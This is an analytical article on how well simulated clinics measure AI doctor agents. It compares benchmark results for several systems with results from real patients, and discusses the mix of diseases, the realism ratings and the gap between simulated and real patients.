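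The researchers included only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the final one, so the original doctors had been right early on about essentially all of them. The board-certified physicians in the simulation missed 22%. This does not show that the original doctors were better, because the selection removed their mistakes, and a second doctor will always disagree with some of a first doctor's correct diagnoses. But 22% is a lot for common conditions with the key evidence on file, and some of the gap is probably due to the original doctors having seen the patients in person.

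An older comparison shows the limits of diagnosing from typed symptoms alone. In *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, three emergency physicians diagnosed 30 emergency patients from the symptoms the patients had entered into an app. On average, their first choice matched the department's final diagnosis in 47% of cases, and one of their top three did in 69%. According to the study, the doctor who treated the patient would likely be more accurate, because that doctor could also examine the patient and probably order tests. In more than a fifth of cases, the physicians listed the right disease but did not rank it first, and in practice they could have settled many of these cases with a test.

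The physicians may have had an advantage because somebody who sees dozens of MIRA's patients will probably notice that the same eight diseases keep coming back, while an agent without a memory starts afresh each time. MIRA may also have had an advantage if its training text included MIMIC-IV records. Ferber and colleagues think this unlikely, because researchers must register to use the database, but they cannot rule it out.

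These doubts matter much more for MIRA's result than for Microsoft's. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians would disappear if the format lowered their score by 10 points more than it lowered MIRA's, which is quite plausible given the forgotten examinations and the list of 246 blood values. MAI-DxO's lead would disappear only if the format lowered physicians' scores by 33 points more than the AI's on the emergency cases, and by 47 points more on the journal cases. The format surely handicaps physicians somewhat, but the handicap would have to be enormous to explain these gaps. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that MAI-DxO is better than a generalist at solving written puzzles by asking for one piece of information at a time. MIRA's result is better evidence that an AI can match experienced physicians in this format than that it surpasses them.

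The builder of a simulated clinic can estimate how much the format handicaps physicians. The physicians first need time to practise with the program, and panels, references and order forms like those they use at work. They should then diagnose simulated patients drawn from their own department's records, leaving out anyone they treated themselves. If the department's doctors were right about 90% of those patients on the first day and the same doctors reach only 75% in the simulation, the format lowers their accuracy by about 15 points. The sample must include patients the department misdiagnosed, or the 90% will be too high and the handicap will be overestimated.

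## How closely the simulation matches real clinical practice

A simulated clinic reproduces the middle of a medical visit fairly well, when the doctor questions the patient and receives test results. It leaves out most of what happens before and after, and its mix of diseases is very different from that of an ordinary clinic. Clinicians have rated simulated consultations as fairly realistic, but the evidence is mixed on the more important question of whether a doctor agent that does well in simulation also does well with people. Models can interview real patients competently, but simulated patients seem to make the job too easy.

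### From triage to follow-up

Before a patient sees a doctor, somebody usually decides how urgent the problem is, a step called triage. None of the four main simulated clinics tests a model on triage. The patient agent appears with a complaint that fits the disease on file.

Simulated clinics leave out patients who give the wrong reason for coming or who get better or worse while waiting. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, on patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a Boston clinic. The clinic's staff had ruled out emergencies, and the researchers had excluded known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Even so, one patient wanted help with a pregnancy-related problem and another with a mental health problem, and neither problem matched the reason on file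 for the visit. A third patient recovered before the appointment.

Simulations preserve history taking better than any other stage, and it may be the most important one. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates from 1975 to 2000 that the history alone is the basis for 75% to 80% of diagnoses. Typed answers still leave out the patient's voice, face and way of walking. Simulations also hide how long an interview takes, because a patient agent produces even a long list of medicines at once. The physicians who supervised AMIE's conversations noted that older patients often needed a lot of time, because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list.

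In the simulation, a physical examination consists of a request from the doctor agent and a one-sentence reply from the examiner agent. The examiner agent normally reports only what the doctor agent asks about, so the simulation tends to leave out the unexpected findings, such as a lump or a bruise, that a real examination also turns up.

Only a few simulated clinics put a price on tests. SDBench totals the cost of tests in dollars, and Chen and colleagues use a price list in GPAgentBench-2K, with $30 for a blood count, $500 for a CT scan and $700 for an MRI. Neither accounts for the delay or harm that tests can cause. In practice, a result may not arrive until the next day, so a doctor who suspects a lung clot has to decide what to do in the meantime. A scan can also reveal a harmless nodule that leads to a risky biopsy.

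The AMIE study suggests that these omissions hide a weakness. Physicians compared AMIE's plans for managing each patient with those of the clinic's primary care providers, without knowing which was which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, but rated AMIE's plans lower for practicality and cost-effectiveness. This may be partly because AMIE could not examine the patients or see their records, so it had more possibilities to rule out.

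Most simulated patients have only one disease that counts, and AgentClinic leaves out hospital patients with several diagnoses. Even the AMIE study accepted only patients with a single main complaint. A patient who comes in about a sore knee and mentions chest pain while leaving would not fit either one.

Some omissions make diagnosis harder in the simulation than in real practice. A real doctor can read earlier records, ask a nurse what she noticed, or ask a relative whether the patient's confusion is new. Schmidgall and colleagues want to add nurses, relatives, administrators and insurance contacts to AgentClinic, along with physical constraints such as limited hospital space.

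Every simulated case also has a definite answer, which real doctors often never get. Eight weeks after each appointment, Brodeur and colleagues had physicians review the patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. In 52 of 98 cases, the diagnosis was still presumed, with no test to confirm it. Many urgent complaints clear up on their own, so nobody finds out whether the doctor was right. Doctors therefore often treat the most likely cause, tell the patient which symptoms to come back for, and wait.

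A doctor can wait to see whether a symptom goes away before ordering tests. A cough that disappears within two weeks, for example, turns out to need no X-ray. A doctor agent has little opportunity to do this without a second visit. In ClinDEF, the consultation ends when the agent names a disease. In GPAgentBench-2K, the agent must commit to a diagnosis before it can treat anyone. AI Hospital grades a treatment plan, but the treatment never takes effect.

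### How common each disease is

During the AMIE study, 18.3% of the clinic's urgent visits concerned the upper airways, ears, eyes, nose or throat. Joint pain and injuries made up 12.5%, skin problems 7.3%, and chest pain or palpitations 3.1%. Another 3.1% were for health promotion and wellness.

The mix of cases in these simulations looks very different from that in real clinics. More than a third of AI Hospital's patients come from surgery departments, and diagnostic puzzles from journals favour diseases that most doctors seldom see. ClinDEF is as likely to select a rare tumour as a cold, unless Tang and colleagues weight its choice of diseases by how common they are. GPAgentBench-2K uses real general-practice records, yet it contains 130 patients whom the GP referred to a cancer specialist, compared with 170 reports of a cough.

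This matters because the meaning of a test result depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that a blood test is positive in 90% of patients with a lung clot and in 10% of those without one. If p is the share of patients with chest pain who have a clot, then:

P(clot | positive) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.1(1 − p))

The table uses made-up figures for 1,000 patients with chest pain in a case set, where 20% have a clot, and 1,000 in a clinic, where 1% do.

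| | Case set | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a clot | 200 | 10 |
| Positive tests in patients with a clot | 180 | 9 |
| Positive tests in patients without a clot | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that a positive test means a clot | 69% | 8% |

A doctor agent that diagnosed a clot after every positive test would be correct about two-thirds of the time in the case set. In the clinic, the same agent using the same test would be wrong eleven times out of twelve, and many healthy people would get blood thinners. The simulated score would not show this problem.

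The mix of diseases also changes the average score. A builder who knows how common each disease is can correct for this:

accuracy in the clinic = Σ (share of disease k in the clinic × accuracy on disease k)

Suppose a doctor agent correctly diagnoses 90% of serious diseases and 60% of minor ones. It would score 75% on a case set with equal numbers of both, but 61.5% in a clinic where 95% of the complaints are minor. If it were better at diagnosing minor complaints than serious ones, it would score higher in the clinic than on the case set. Reweighting the results to match the clinic's mix of cases corrects for this difference, but it can't account for types of patients missing from the case set, especially those who have nothing wrong with them.

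### What the realism ratings measure

The three clinicians who rated AgentClinic's consultations gave the doctor agent 6.2 out of 10 for realism and 5.8 for empathy. They complained that it made poor opening statements and basic errors, fixated on one diagnosis and lacked diligence. It also went straight to the symptoms without an inviting first question. Most of these are faults in the model under test, which a simulated clinic is supposed to expose, so the doctor agent's ratings are a poor measure of the simulation's quality. The examiner agent's 6.3 is more relevant, because an incomplete blood panel from the examiner affects every doctor agent. The clinicians did not rate the encounter as a whole.

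ClinDEF's reviewers passed 93.5% of its cases, which is good evidence that the parts of a case are consistent with each other, but not that the cases vary as much as real patients do.

When Almansoori and colleagues tested MedAgentSim, two doctors tried to spot the person among the agents and were right in three of eight judgements. The team draws a bolder conclusion, reporting a failure rate of 62.5%, "indicating high behavioral realism".

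Random guesses would be wrong 75% of the time, but about one attempt in three would still produce at least three correct answers. The Wilson interval for the true detection rate runs from 14% to 69%, so the results do not show whether doctors can spot the person. One of the two doctors named the patient in three of the four videos and was right once.

More videos would not entirely solve this, because a person inside the simulation has to follow its rules. If doctors cannot tell that person from an agent, the agents may be lifelike, or the format may make people seem artificial. A stronger test would mix transcripts of real consultations with simulated ones and ask clinicians which are real.

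### A wider set of actions in GPAgentBench-2K

GPAgentBench-2K, from August 2026, includes some stages of clinical practice that other simulations leave out. Its 2,428 cases come from real visits to general practitioners, and two senior physicians checked that each diagnosis or referral was justified. The doctor agent can question and examine the patient, order tests, diagnose, treat or refer. The doctor agents in AI Hospital and AgentClinic cannot refer patients, so they must solve every case themselves.

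The models found it hard to recognise which patients needed a specialist. Of the 485 test patients, the GP could treat 284 and the other 201 needed a referral. A model that never referred anyone would therefore be right for 58.6% of patients, and only one of the 16 models in the main comparison did better than that.

| Doctor model | Right choice between treating and referring | Average cost of tests |
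|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.2% | $218 |
| Any model that never refers | 58.6% | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.7% | $146 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.3% | $147 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | $253 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | $231 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.2% | $34 |

This shows that the models were poor at identifying which patients to refer. Never referring would still not be a good policy, since a missed cancer is much worse than a needless appointment. The labels may be partly at fault, because the decision to refer also depends on local custom and a practice's capacity. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that referral norms differ between institutions, and the doctor agent's prompt does not describe these norms.

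The doctor agent also has few tests to choose from. The collection includes 584 different test items, but the prompt lists the examinations and tests available for each patient, and patients had an average of only 2.9 tests. The list is based on what the original GP ordered, so it also hints at what the GP suspected. Without it, models would probably lose even more accuracy when they have to choose tests.

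To check the patient agent, two senior physicians read 32 complete consultations, two from each model. They judged 96.9% of the patient's replies consistent with the record and 93.8% plausible for a real patient. In 87.5% of the consultations, the patient also kept to its assigned personality, memory and language skills. The physicians agreed closely with each other, which makes this better evidence than AgentClinic's ratings. But if 6.2% of replies are implausible and these occur at random, a consultation with five replies has about a 27% chance of containing at least one. Judging replies one at a time also cannot show whether the patients are too alike, which is the main fault *The Average Patient* found in psychiatric simulations.

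A simulated patient's personality can conflict with the medical record, because confusion in real patients can be a symptom as well as an obstacle to the interview. The program pairs each record with a sampled persona, which may be moderately or highly disoriented. One record describes an alert 28-year-old man with tension headaches, whom the GP sent home. If he were given the highly disoriented persona, a sensible doctor would suspect a dangerous brain condition and send him to hospital, but the grader would count that as a needless referral.

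GPAgentBench-2K also provides some evidence that skills learned in a simpler simulation may not carry over to a fuller one. DoctorAgent-RL had learned to diagnose in a simulator where it could only ask questions and name a disease. In the fuller simulation, it was right in 41.0% of cases, compared with 40.4% for the untrained model it was based on. It also spent more than a third of its turns repeating questions. Moving from a simulation to real patients is a larger change than moving between these two simulations.

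### When people replace the simulated patient

Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave members of the public written medical scenarios and let them ask a language model for help. Breda and colleagues report that accuracy was 94.9% when the models read the scenarios themselves and 34.5% when people relayed the information, and they attribute the drop largely to incomplete or distorted descriptions. The lower figure counts the conditions that participants named at the end, so it also includes cases where the model made a correct suggestion and the participant overlooked it.

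Bean and colleagues also repeated the test with simulated users, but the results did not predict the failures seen with real people. This is the most direct evidence against relying on patient agents. In CRAFT-MD, GPT-4 scored about 20 points lower when it talked to a patient agent instead of reading the case. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models scored about 60 points lower when they talked to people. The two tests differ too much for the gap between these drops to measure anything, but a larger drop with people is what one would expect if patient agents are too helpful.

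The experiment still differs considerably from a real medical visit. The participants were acting out a scenario, so they had no pain of their own to describe and little reason to persist. They also led the conversation, whereas a doctor agent in a simulated clinic is supposed to lead it.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar gap outside medicine. It compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, too uniform in style, and lacked realistic frustration and ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. They also gave more positive feedback than people did. Patients and customers want different things, but patient agents run on the same kinds of model and have the same tendency to cooperate.

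### AMIE and 100 clinic patients

AMIE is unusually informative because it has undergone both kinds of test. In earlier studies with trained actors, it outperformed primary care physicians at diagnosis and treatment planning, but the physicians could communicate only by text, which is not how they normally work.

Brodeur and colleagues had 100 real patients describe their problem to AMIE up to five days before their appointment. A physician watched each conversation and could stop it. AMIE questioned the patient and listed possible diagnoses. The clinic's doctors, residents and nurse practitioners received the transcript. The analysis covers the 98 patients who kept their appointments.

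AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 cases (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 75% of cases and among its first seven in 90%. Most simulated clinics accept only one answer, so the 56% is most comparable to their scores, though AMIE worked without examinations or tests.

Physicians found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's list of diagnoses and the primary care provider's. AMIE's advantage in the simulations did not reappear once the providers could see their patients, examine them and read their records. Its ability to interview patients did carry over, and physicians rated its conversations more highly than in the earlier simulation, although that simulation had used an older model.

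Real patients trusted AMIE less than actors had in simulation. Fewer than half thought that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors don't have their own medical secrets at stake. AgentClinic collects patient agents' opinions of their doctor, but these are even weaker evidence of whether real patients would trust it.

Several features of the study probably flattered one side or the other:

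- The primary care providers often knew what AMIE had suggested. Of the 60 who filled in a survey, 44 had read its transcript or summary before the visit. This may have improved their own diagnoses.
- It may also have made AMIE look more accurate, because the provider's presumption became the final diagnosis when no test settled the matter. AMIE tended to be more accurate in those cases than in the ones that a test confirmed.
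- The reviewers could partly tell the two sources apart. They guessed which was AMIE's in 84% of cases and guessed correctly in 59%, so about 70% of their guesses were right.
- The patients were a selected group. The clinic had 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and only 140 eligible patients agreed to take part. They needed a computer and had to have English as their primary language, and they were younger than the clinic's usual patients.

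No supervisor had to stop a conversation, which is encouraging. But even if 3% of such conversations needed stopping, a run of 100 with no stops would occur about one time in twenty. Supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as still to come.

### Thousands of people with everyday symptoms

Breda and colleagues tested SymptomAI, another Google system, on a much larger group. In the United States, 13,917 people used the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of the agent, assigned at random. The basic version let the user lead the conversation. Two others covered the standard questions of a medical history, and the remaining two chose their own questions.

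The four versions that led the interview were on average 27.6% more accurate than the basic one. This supports the central idea of a simulated clinic, that a doctor agent needs to ask questions and not just respond. It may also help explain the poor results that Bean and colleagues found, since their participants had to decide themselves what to mention.

Letting the agent choose its own questions brought no measurable advantage. The correct diagnosis was among the first five diagnoses in 77.5% of cases with the standard questions and in 72.1% when the agent chose its own, a difference that could be due to chance. Simulated clinics test how well a doctor agent chooses its questions, but for everyday complaints a fixed list may work about as well. The choice could matter more for the harder diseases in most case sets, or when the agent also has to order tests.

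For 517 of the users, clinicians read the same conversations and listed their own diagnoses. SymptomAI's lists were correct more often than the clinicians' lists. But the clinicians had not asked the questions, and might have learned other things if they had. The comparison therefore shows that the model interprets interviews well, but not that it conducts them better than clinicians do.

The reference diagnoses are also weaker than in the AMIE study. Only 1,228 users, or 9%, reported a diagnosis from a health professional, and nobody checked it against their medical records. Some had received it before they talked to SymptomAI, so hindsight could have shaped what they told it. A person who already knows she has a sinus infection will probably mention the pressure in her face, just as someone writing a case includes the facts that matter.

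Neither study shows whether a simulated clinic would have predicted its results, because neither ran the same versions of its agent on simulated copies of the same patients. SymptomAI's data would make such a test possible, since Breda and colleagues are releasing the conversations, without identifying details, to qualified researchers. A builder could turn a few hundred of them into case files, have all five versions question the resulting patient agents, and compare each version's accuracy with its accuracy on real users. Five versions can be ranked in 120 ways, so an exact match between the two rankings would be unlikely to happen by chance. However, each case file would contain only what a user told one version, so the builder would have to call some users back to find out what they might have told the other versions.
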